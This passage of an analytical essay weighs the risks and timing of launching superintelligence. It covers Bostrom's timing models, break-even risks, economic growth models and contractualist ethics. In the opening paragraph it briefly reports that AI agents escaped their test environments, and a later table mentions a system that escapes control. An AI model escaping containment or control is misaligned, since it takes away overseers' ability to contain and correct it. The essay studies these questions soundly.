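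Aaronson has since become much more worried, even though some of the hoped-for benefits of AI have arrived. In 2023 he noted that ChatGPT did not seem to have killed anyone, and advised people to "hold our fire". By September 2026, AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but AI agents had also escaped from their test environments. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation.

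### How small risks add up

A risk limit that sounds strict for one model can be reckless if every developer applies it to every model. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths is for a single model with a one-in-a-million risk. At a 2% risk, the figure would be 160 million. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it can claim the same right for the next, and so can its competitors.

If each release carries a separate probability *p* of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is

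> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Number of releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, which is what Häggström means by "a few dozen". The leading companies together could release that many models within a few years. To keep the total risk of 35 releases below 2%, each would need a risk below about one in 1,700. No company adds the other companies' risks to its own, so each could stay within its own limit while the total kept rising.

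The formula treats the risk from each release as independent of the others, which is probably wrong. If the danger is a flaw that all the companies' training methods share, several harmless releases are some evidence that later ones will be harmless too. But the flaw might become deadly only once models reach a certain level of ability. In that case, the risk would be almost zero for early releases and high for later ones, so a good record would offer little reassurance.

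Releasing the same models more slowly would not by itself reduce the total risk. Thirty-five releases that each carry a 2% risk together carry a 51% risk, whether they take five years or ten. A slowdown makes people safer in the long run only if developers use the extra time to make each model less dangerous or learn enough to cancel the most dangerous ones.

### The dangers that slow AI leaves in place

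Opponents of a slowdown point out that threats other than AI could also kill people on a vast scale. Bostrom argues that a pause would leave the world exposed for longer to these threats and to misuse of existing AI. A superintelligence that shared human values might help prevent wars or counter new biological weapons.

This cost is real, and the 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of its size. The superforecasters estimated a chance of about 9% that by 2100 some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They attributed 2.1 percentage points of that to AI, according to Digital Watch. That leaves roughly 7% for all other causes, or about 0.09% a year.

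On the generous assumption that superintelligence would remove all the other dangers as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would add 0.09 percentage points to the risk from those dangers. To offset this, the delay would only have to reduce the risk from AI from 2.1% to about 2.0%. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it to about 1.2%, which is much harder. The objection is therefore weak against a short slowdown that makes AI even slightly safer, but considerably stronger against a long ban.

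AI also affects the other dangers. Biological weapons are among the most serious, and more capable AI could help people make them as well as defend against them. Bostrom himself thinks that if death rates change sharply as AI approaches human level, they are more likely to rise than fall. New weapons, swarms of drones or a war between rival powers could kill people long before new medicines finished trials. He takes this as a reason not to wait long once such AI exists, but it is also a reason not to hurry to build it before there are defences against those weapons.

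## Weighing the two for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing*, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if the goal is to give those alive today as much life as possible. His model leaves out future generations and consent. He sensibly advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, because a modest change to one assumption can move the best launch date by a decade.

### The break-even risk

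Suppose people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never having it. If they launch it, it kills everyone with probability *x*, and otherwise it makes life longer and better. The break-even risk is the value of *x* at which a person's expected gain equals their expected loss.

Let *m* be a person's yearly risk of death and *q* the quality of a year of life. The subscript 0 stands for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* can expect 1/*m* more years, so launching is the better bet if

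> (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> > *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>

which is the same as

> *x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, it is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If quality of life also doubles, these figures rise to 99% and 67%.

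The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years. At that level of risk, everyone would probably die on launch, and the gamble looks worthwhile only because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

It also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. There are about 3,000 billionaires, so average lifespan would rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000. If one person in ten got the treatment, the break-even risk would be 77%. For someone who would never get it, the break-even risk is zero.

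The more modest gain of 20 years shows how much people's interests differ. The break-even risk is then 20 divided by the sum of 20 and the person's remaining years. The last two columns below assume that patients must wait ten years after the launch for the treatment, perhaps because of clinical trials.

| Person | Expected years left | Break-even risk, treatment at once | Chance of living ten more years | Break-even risk, treatment after ten years |
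|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with two-year median survival | 2.9 | 87% | 3% | 18% |
| Person in their early eighties | 9 | 69% | 33% | 43% |
| Person in their mid-forties | 40 | 33% | 98% | 33% |
| Person in their mid-twenties | 60 | 25% | 99% | 25% |

If treatment comes at once, the sick and the old should accept far more risk than the young, as Bostrom says. But if it takes ten years, a dying patient should accept less risk than a healthy 25-year-old, because she would face the full risk of the launch and almost certainly die before the treatment arrived. The same is true of an old person in a country with a long wait for access.

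### When waiting pays

Most supporters of a slowdown don't want to give up superintelligence for ever, so for them the question is when to launch it. Let *p* be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that *p* falls as safety research advances. If life after a successful launch would be so long and good that a few more years of ordinary life hardly matter, people should maximise their chance of reaching it, which is the chance of living until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well.

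A year's wait reduces a person's chance of living until the launch by about *m*. That loss matters only if the launch would have gone well, so it costs *m*(1 − *p*). In return, the launch becomes safer. Waiting therefore pays as long as

> yearly fall in *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*)

These are the results when *p* is 20%:

| Person | Yearly risk of death | Yearly fall in *p* that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
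| Person in their mid-eighties | 6% | 4.8 percentage points |
| World average | 0.77% | 0.6 points |
| 30-year-old | 0.1% | 0.08 points |

The person in their mid-eighties needs safety to improve 60 times as fast as the 30-year-old does. The patient with a two-year median survival shouldn't wait at all. Even if a year of research removed the danger completely, she would have only a 71% chance of living through that year, compared with an 80% chance of surviving a launch today.

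For the world as a whole, a one-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to 19.4%. If the risk starts at 5%, the wait must cut it by about a seventh. If it starts at 0.5%, even eliminating it would not justify the wait, because more people would die during the year than an immediate launch would be expected to kill. People who share values can therefore disagree about a short pause because they disagree about the starting risk.

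All this assumes that a successful launch would save everyone who would otherwise die. Suppose instead that a one-year slowdown leads to only 460,000 deaths, the low estimate. With *p* at 20%, the slowdown saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 22,000. If it leads to 51 million deaths, the high estimate, it must lower that probability by half a percentage point. Unless AI could also reverse ageing, counting lives in this way overstates the case for speed, because the people who die waiting are mostly old.

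### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom builds a fuller version of the waiting rule, which also counts the years people live before the launch. He sets everyone's yearly risk of death at 2.5% before the launch and 0.07% after it, and assumes that safety research removes the same proportion of the remaining danger each year. The best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to

> (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

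where *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if research removes 10% of the danger a year. The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom reports. A commenter noticed that one of his figures was wrong, and the 31 years below is the corrected value.

| Danger removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
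| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate or slow rate. If research makes no progress, people die during the wait with no gain in safety, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. In the top right-hand cell, an immediate launch gives people more expected life than waiting, even with a 95% chance of killing everyone and no prospect of improvement, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years.

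The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom chose a 2.5% yearly risk of death because it gives people an average of 40 more years. But real people face a low risk for decades and then a high one, and about 0.77% of the world's population dies in a given year, less than a third of his figure.

If launching AI today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone and research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's death rate would make the best wait eight months, with a 19% risk at launch. The real death rate would make it about ten years, even allowing for the ageing of today's population, with a risk of about 7%. So a wait of several years may be better than Bostrom suggests on his own person-affecting view.

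### Impatience, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom next considers people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years after a successful launch then count as about 33, and the 40 years without a launch count as 18. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who finds the 97% figure absurd may simply doubt that a year of life in the 31st century should count as much as one next year.

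By contrast, the prospect of better lives after the launch favors launching sooner. If life becomes twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72% and the best waits get shorter. But even unlimited improvement would not justify launching regardless of the risk, because people have to survive the launch to benefit from it. With a 3% discount rate and research that removes 10% of the danger a year, waiting is still worthwhile whenever the risk is above 34%.

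People who discount the future care less about gaining extra centuries, which is a reason to wait, but they also dislike putting off a better life, which is a reason to hurry. If life after advanced AI is enough of an improvement, discounting favors hurrying overall.

People may also be risk-averse about their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them instantly. Bostrom represents this with a formula in which doubling a person's lifespan makes it 67% more valuable, not 100%. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, assuming research removes 10% of the danger each year.

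| Assumptions | Best wait, risk today 20% | Best wait, risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Using the real death rate makes less difference here, but it still changes the third row from "launch at once" to a wait of a little over two years.

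Bostrom concludes that risk aversion doesn't change the overall picture much. That conclusion depends on his estimate of risk aversion, which comes from studies of how people value ordinary lifespans. Nobody has measured how people value a lifespan of 1,400 years. Someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 has a break-even risk of 50% before any discounting.

Even in the cautious version, the bottom right-hand case, people wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. More research could make the launch safer, but in the model, the deaths and impatience from another year of waiting would outweigh the improvement.

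### Who counts as worst off

So far everyone's interests have counted equally. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the people he thinks should want one (the sick, the old and the poor) are among the worst off.

Whether waiting is worthwhile can depend heavily on how people's interests are weighted. Suppose nine young people each have a 0.1% yearly risk of death and one old person has a 6% risk. Their average risk is 0.69%, so at *p* = 20% waiting is worthwhile if the danger falls by more than 0.55 percentage points a year. That threshold rises to 1.26 points if the old person's interests count three times as much as anyone else's, and drops to 0.25 points if each young person's interests count three times as much as the old person's.

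It matters, then, whether old people are worse off than young ones. Bostrom considers four ways to judge this:

- By the years people have left, the old are worse off, which favours an earlier launch.
- By the years they have already had, the young are worse off, which favours waiting.
- By the total length of their lives, the answer differs between countries.
- By whether they have had a full life of about 70 years, the young are worse off, since they might still miss it.

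Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because the child has lived less time.

Bostrom finds total lifespan more plausible. In rich countries, he expects people who are now about 80 to have the shortest total lifespans. Younger people should benefit from decades of medical progress, while centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. On this measure, giving extra weight to short lives again favours an earlier launch in those countries. He admits that the result is unclear in poor countries, where many children die young.

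Comparing people across countries weakens the argument further. A French 80-year-old can expect to live to about 91, while a Kenyan newborn can expect to live to about 64. Even if medical progress adds 15 years to the Kenyan child's life, she will die much younger than the French person. A prioritarian who cares about total lifespan should therefore give more weight to the child, and once she has survived infancy, she is more likely than the 80-year-old to live until a later, safer launch. Her poverty is a reason for speed, since she has more to gain from a richer world, but only if she would share in the wealth.

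The measure that favours the young most is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which treats a human life as a cup that is full at about 70. Dying before then is bad, but living far beyond it adds little, so the prospect of living 1,400 years loses much of its appeal. The old have little to lose from a failed launch because they have already had a full life, while the young could lose most of theirs. On this view, the best launch date is much later.

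Bostrom thinks people who hold the full cup view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If superintelligence restored people to youthful health among healthy friends, he sees no reason for their lives to stop being valuable at 70. This is a good reply to the claim that extra years are worthless, but it doesn't settle whether an 80-year-old's chance of a second lifetime should outweigh a child's chance of a first. Someone can value extra years at any age and still think the child has a stronger claim to the first 70.

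A related worry is that healthy people might keep postponing the launch. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so each new group has its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that it could happen if one company or an international body controlled the date.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

In the models so far, safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers could study the dangerous system itself, and then slow down after they had solved the easier problems. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, companies are still working towards a system capable enough to launch. In the second, they have one and are holding it back.

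In one of his scenarios, the first phase lasts five years and research removes 10% of the danger a year. Once the system exists, that rate jumps to 70% a year for 0.3 years, then falls to 25% for one year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause after the system exists is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

These answers follow closely from the model's assumptions. The fastest burst of progress lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months), and the next burst ends at 1.3 years. People in the model pause until research slows down and then launch. If research stayed useful for four years, the best pause could be several times as long. Bostrom gives a good reason to expect a burst of progress, but nobody knows how long it would last.

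He also considers speeding up the first phase. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capable system quickly and then take time before launching it. In the 20% case, the best plan is to reach it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later.

The advice depends on people pausing before launching a finished system. In this scenario, rushing to a capable system and launching it without a pause carries a 20% risk. Pausing for 1.3 years first cuts the risk to about 10%, while taking the full five years and launching without a pause gives about 12%. Someone who doubts that competing companies would hold back a finished system should therefore prefer a slower approach.

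A company that is ahead can use its lead for extra safety work. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a rival catches up, but he says that any company's lead is only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need an agreement between rivals, and they may need to negotiate it before they are close to the AI they are competing to build.

Amodei also thinks delay is most useful when researchers have powerful systems to study, but he wants companies to slow down now. Häggström had feared that *Optimal Timing* would encourage Amodei to race ahead.

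Safety tests could make a fixed pause unnecessary. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone fails 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario, when people start out not knowing how dangerous the system is, even these crude tests cut the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%, though they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to three. In some other scenarios they allow an earlier launch. With such tests, the best plan is to launch when the results are good enough, not on a date chosen in advance. This favors approval rules over fixed bans, as long as the people in charge would act on a bad result.

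Medical progress from other sources would also make it easier to wait. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fifty more years of safety research would then expose people to no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. If Javorsky is right that specialised models can deliver much of the medical progress people hope for, the sick and the old have less need of an early superintelligence.

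### The objections

The 97% figure drew the sharpest criticism. One reader pointed out in a comment on the online version that the arithmetic would be the same if superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years each to the other 3%. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. The reader argued that the real gamble is worse, because if it fails nobody is left to rebuild.

Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave people very unequal. The first point is fair, since the 97% comes from his simplest model. But the reader's comparison also works with lower figures. One of the cautious cases ends in a launch with a 21% risk, which has the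 same expected death toll as killing 1.7 billion people for the benefit of the rest.

Other critics object that the paper ignores future generations. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have staked everything on any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories are given weight, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He also thinks governments in practice care far more about living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future.

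The critic responded by imagining that everyone in the world became infertile but lived happily to the end. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, though in Bostrom's model nobody would have lost anything. This is a strong objection to using the model alone as a guide to policy. Häggström objects more sharply. He thinks the restriction to living people lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper that may never appear.

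Survey evidence offers some support to both sides. Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare a disaster that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone, and only about a quarter thought extinction was uniquely bad. That share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future, which suggests that most people care about future generations when prompted to think about them.

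The third objection is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that they also want their children to be happy, the world to survive, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom accepts that love for children is a reason to wait, but notes that people also love their parents, which is a reason to hurry. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it.

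The cancellation applies only to family members now alive. Wanting future grandchildren, or wanting humanity to continue, gives people a reason to slow AI but no matching reason to speed it up. Häggström adds that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would be more likely to dismiss the question as absurd than to name a percentage.

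Even moderate concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. A commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit those who come later. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction falls from about 19% to 6%.

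The 10% is an average, so the trade is less favorable for some people than it looks. A healthy 30-year-old would almost certainly live through the 11 years, while about half of French 80-year-olds would not. Most of the sacrifice would fall on people who are old or ill today.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, has studied how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for economic growth. In the basic model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses when to stop using AI permanently, and it keeps the wealth gained by then.

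Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate (10%) divided by the yearly risk (1%).

The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should use AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer, after running a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit fades faster, so that a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

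Poorer people should accept more risk in this model. On the second assumption, people with half the income should use AI for about 11 years, at a risk of 11%. This gives some support to the charge that caution is easier for people who are well off. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones similarly found that a rich society can do best by holding back growth for safety. But the poor should take the greater risk only if they would share equally in the growth. In the World Bank's optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises growth three times as much in rich countries as in developing ones.

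Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that if people spend more on safety as they get richer, faster growth could shorten the period in which humanity can destroy itself but won't yet pay for enough protection. This works only if the growth doesn't bring the danger too quickly.

Jones's results change if AI also cuts death rates, because people should then accept much more risk, as Bostrom notes. A billionaire has little use for another billion dollars but may badly want another 40 years. If AI halved everyone's yearly risk of death, their life expectancy would double and the break-even risk would be 50%, however little they cared about money. The prospect of cures is therefore a much stronger reason than wealth to accept a risk of extinction.

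### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and began with an argument for haste. Humanity might one day settle other star systems and support vast numbers of people, so he estimated that each second of delay prevents more than 100 trillion possible lives.

But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, extinction would lose all of it and a one-year delay only a billionth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years. By this calculation, it would hardly matter if a slowdown deprived a whole generation of the chance of rejuvenation.

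The waiting rule also applies on this view, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. That chance is below 0.09% on the superforecasters' estimates. At *p* = 20%, waiting is worthwhile even if safety research lowers the risk from AI by only 0.07 percentage points a year.

The next table compares three launch dates, again assuming a 20% risk today and research that removes 10% of the danger a year. The last row uses the 0.09% figure, which overstates the danger of waiting.

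| | Launch now | Wait 10 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction at launch | 20% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a person alive today reaches the good outcome, at Bostrom's death rate | 80% | 72% | 29% |
| The same chance, at real death rates | 80% | about 86% | about 40% |
| Chance that humanity reaches it | 80% | 92% | 96% |

With Bostrom's death rate, the order of the options is exactly reversed under the impersonal view, so launching now is best for people alive today and worst for humanity. With real death rates, waiting ten years is better than launching now under both views, which differ only over the much longer wait. If research made the launch safer much more slowly, the two views would start to differ at a shorter wait.

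On the impersonal view, humanity shouldn't wait for ever, because other dangers add up and a permanent ban would lose whatever superintelligence could do for later generations. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. The waiting rule gives a similar answer if safety research is slow. If research removes only 2% of the danger a year, humanity should launch once the risk is down to about 4%.

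Häggström distrusts both kinds of calculation as guides to policy. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. Häggström later said he felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this literally, since it could seem to justify almost any sacrifice by living people. He now has the same fear about *Optimal Timing*, which could seem to justify risking everyone's life for a cure.

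*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity. Safety research can therefore lead them to launch too early. If a new technique cuts the risk of a launch from 60% to 30%, a selfish, elderly leader who would have waited may go ahead, even though waiting would still be better for humanity.

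## When it is fair to impose a risk or a wait on others

A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor and giving them the visitor's organs. Four more people would survive, yet almost everyone thinks killing the visitor would be terrible. Similarly, slowing AI might wrong the people who die waiting even if it saves more lives overall, and racing ahead might wrong the people it endangers even if it is a good bet on average.

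### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Andreessen's "a form of murder" overstates the charge, because murder normally involves an intention to kill and supporters of a slowdown don't want patients to die. A more defensible charge is that they let patients die, and that this is just as bad. Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is always as bad as killing them. But he was writing about famine, and his view implies that buying something trivial instead of saving a starving stranger is as bad as killing that stranger. If he is right, supporters of a slowdown are in the same position as most people in rich countries, including investors who fund chatbots instead of buying mosquito nets.

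Most people think killing is worse than letting die. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that if others were allowed to kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community and not to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out this argument. Jeff McMahan accepted that there is a difference but doubted it could be very large. In a 1993 passage that Stafforini quotes in *doing and allowing*, he found it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than another person's whole life.

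A ban on frontier AI is hard to place in either category. The government acts, but it acts on companies, and the patients die of a disease. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar cases. In one of McMahan's, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up, and his enemy pulls the net away. In another, a woman learns that her accountant is about to mistakenly give a tenth of her income to a starving village, and she phones to stop him. The enemy and the woman both remove something that would have saved lives, but the enemy seems to have killed the man, while the woman seems only to have let the villagers die.

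Under McMahan's test for the difference, removing a protection counts as letting someone die only if the person removing it also provided it, and it either needs more of their effort or has not yet started to work. Anthropic easily passes this test when it slows its own research, because Anthropic was providing the help, which was unfinished and had not reached anyone. A government that stops Anthropic fails the test because the government did not provide the help.

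It would still be odd to say that the government killed the patients, since there was no net yet. In *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, Hanser (1999) put preventing a rescue in a separate category. He thought that someone who does this harms the victim and infringes their rights, as a killer does, but that the act is morally on a par with letting the victim die, except that it is worse when the means of rescue belong to somebody else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland similarly place removing a barrier to harm between killing and letting die, and surveys suggest that ordinary people do too. A government ban is therefore more serious than a company's decision to pause, but less serious than killing.

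Defenders of a slowdown sometimes reply that nobody has a right to discoveries that don't exist yet. That is a good defence of researchers who quit and companies that slow down voluntarily, but not of a ban. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not wronged the patients who needed it. A ban is more like holding back a stranger who is throwing a rope to a drowning man, which seriously wrongs him even though he may have no right to the rope. The patients' complaint is weaker than the drowning man's because nobody knows whether the research would have saved them. But people who fear an AI catastrophe can't be sure it would happen either, so uncertainty weakens their complaint too.

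There can also be good reasons to block a rescue. Suppose a police officer stops a man who is speeding through a crowded market to get his dying wife to hospital. Even if the wife dies, most people would think the officer was right, because the husband was endangering everyone in the market.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan has argued that officials who keep drugs from patients actively kill them. In a review of her 2017 book, *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Anomaly replies that some people die and others live under any set of rules, including building codes and traffic laws, and that it is strange to call officials killers for enforcing a rule everyone had good reason to accept in advance. Flanigan herself supports limits on antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can kill other people. A patient who takes an untested cancer drug risks mainly her own life, while a company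 that launches superintelligence to cure her risks everyone's lives. By Flanigan's own reasoning, a government could stop the launch, but it would need a much stronger justification for stopping a specialised model that only designs cancer drugs.

Racing can also be more than one kind of act:

| Who acts | What they do | If people die as a result |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Slows its own work | It let them die |
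| AI company | Launches a system that escapes control | It killed them, though not on purpose |
| Government | Bans frontier development | It blocked their rescue |
| Government | Lets companies race | It let the companies kill them |

If killing is worse than letting die, companies have a reason to be cautious that doesn't depend on how many lives AI would save or cost overall. The same distinction seems to favour governments standing back, because they would be imposing a ban but only allowing a race. But governments have a special duty to protect people. Human rights law forbids them to take life arbitrarily and also requires them to guard against foreseeable threats from private companies. Supporters of slowing AI and supporters of speeding it can both appeal to that law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life, but also notes that UNESCO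 has urged states to use AI to protect the same right by improving health.

Wording can also change how people judge the same outcome. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying. "A slowdown will kill patients" and "patients will have to do without AI's cures for longer" can likewise describe the same deaths. The baseline is fast AI in the first description and today's medicine in the second.

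### What each person could say against a choice

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known account of why comparing total benefits and harms is not enough. In his view, contractualism, an act is right only if the person doing it could justify it to everyone it affects, using a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People compare their complaints one at a time and can't add them together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Ann has the gravest complaint, so she should be saved however many people would get headaches.

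Contractualism rules out some common arguments about AI. A slowdown might make a billion people wait for a better chatbot or a slightly higher income. A utilitarian would add up their losses, but a contractualist would compare each person's loss separately with the death of a patient or of someone killed in an AI disaster. Convenience and extra wealth for people who are already comfortable would then count for very little on either side of the debate.

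It is harder to say how a contractualist should treat risk. Johann Frick illustrates the difficulty with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated with one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third protects 999,000 children completely and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors know.

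Frick judges each vaccine by the children's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. He would choose the second vaccine, because a tiny risk of death is better for every child than the certainty of a paralysed leg. He would reject the third, because the 1,000 named children would have no chance of survival. Other contractualists judge by the losses people end up with, or *ex post*. About 1,000 children would also die with the second vaccine, and each would have a graver complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so these contractualists would choose the first. Scanlon originally judged *ex post* but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

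Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that neither method works. If people judge a principle by the losses that result from it, they can permit almost nothing. Even building a useful bridge would be wrong if one person died because of it, since that person could reject any principle that allowed it. If people judge by prospects, and everyone faces similar risks and benefits, they will choose whatever is best on average, which brings back the adding up of gains and losses across people that contractualists wanted to avoid.

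Both of Fried's problems arise with AI. If AI would lead to any important cure, a long slowdown would almost certainly leave somebody dead who could have lived, and that person could object to it. A race with a 20% risk of extinction would probably cause no such deaths, but it might kill everyone. Looking only for certain victims would therefore forbid the slowdown and allow the race, which is absurd. Rüger more sensibly suggests considering how likely people are to end up with a complaint. The gravest complaint on each side is then an early death, so Scanlon would let numbers break the tie, and the decision would again depend on how many people each course was likely to kill.

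Looking at people's prospects gives a less familiar result, because a slowdown affects the young and the old so differently. In one hypothetical case, a one-year slowdown lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 20% to 19%. As in the earlier break-even example, a successful launch leads to a treatment that adds 20 years to a person's life. The table shows how the slowdown changes each person's life expectancy.

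| Person | Treatment at once | Treatment ten years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with two-year median survival | −4.4 years | +0.05 years |
| Person in their early eighties | −1.2 years | −0.2 years |
| Person in their mid-twenties | +1.0 years | +1.0 years |

If the treatment comes at once, the slowdown takes more than four years from the dying patient and gives a young person only one. A strict contractualist who follows Frick's method would reject the slowdown on the patient's behalf, even if billions of young people would gain from it. This is a serious argument for speed, and it doesn't depend on total gains exceeding total losses. If the treatment takes ten years to arrive, the young person has the strongest complaint, which is against an immediate launch. The dying patient would also gain slightly from the slowdown, mostly because a catastrophe would come a year later. But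 if the treatment added centuries of life, the old would have the stronger complaint whether it came at once or after ten years.

Frick himself would not apply the method in every case. He imagines a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use up the money for safety work that would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other workers from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because certain death is a graver complaint than an extra two-point risk. But with 1,000 workers the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that at some such number Jones should be left to die. His reason is the "much greater loss of life", which is a total across people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average, so he would hardly treat a dying patient's complaint as decisive either.

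Rüger's main objection to Frick's method is that prospects depend too heavily on what people happen to know. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, who will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of being the victim. On Rüger's figures, each has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weakest box, so Frick's method would let the person inside die because nobody can see who it is.

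This objection matters for a slowdown, because most of the people who would miss a cure ten years from now are healthy today and don't know they will need it, so each has only a weak complaint beforehand. Suppose a blood test could tell people whether they would die of cancer in 2037. A slowdown would then be much harder to justify by Frick's method, even though the same people would die. It seems wrong for the decision to depend on whether someone has invented the test.

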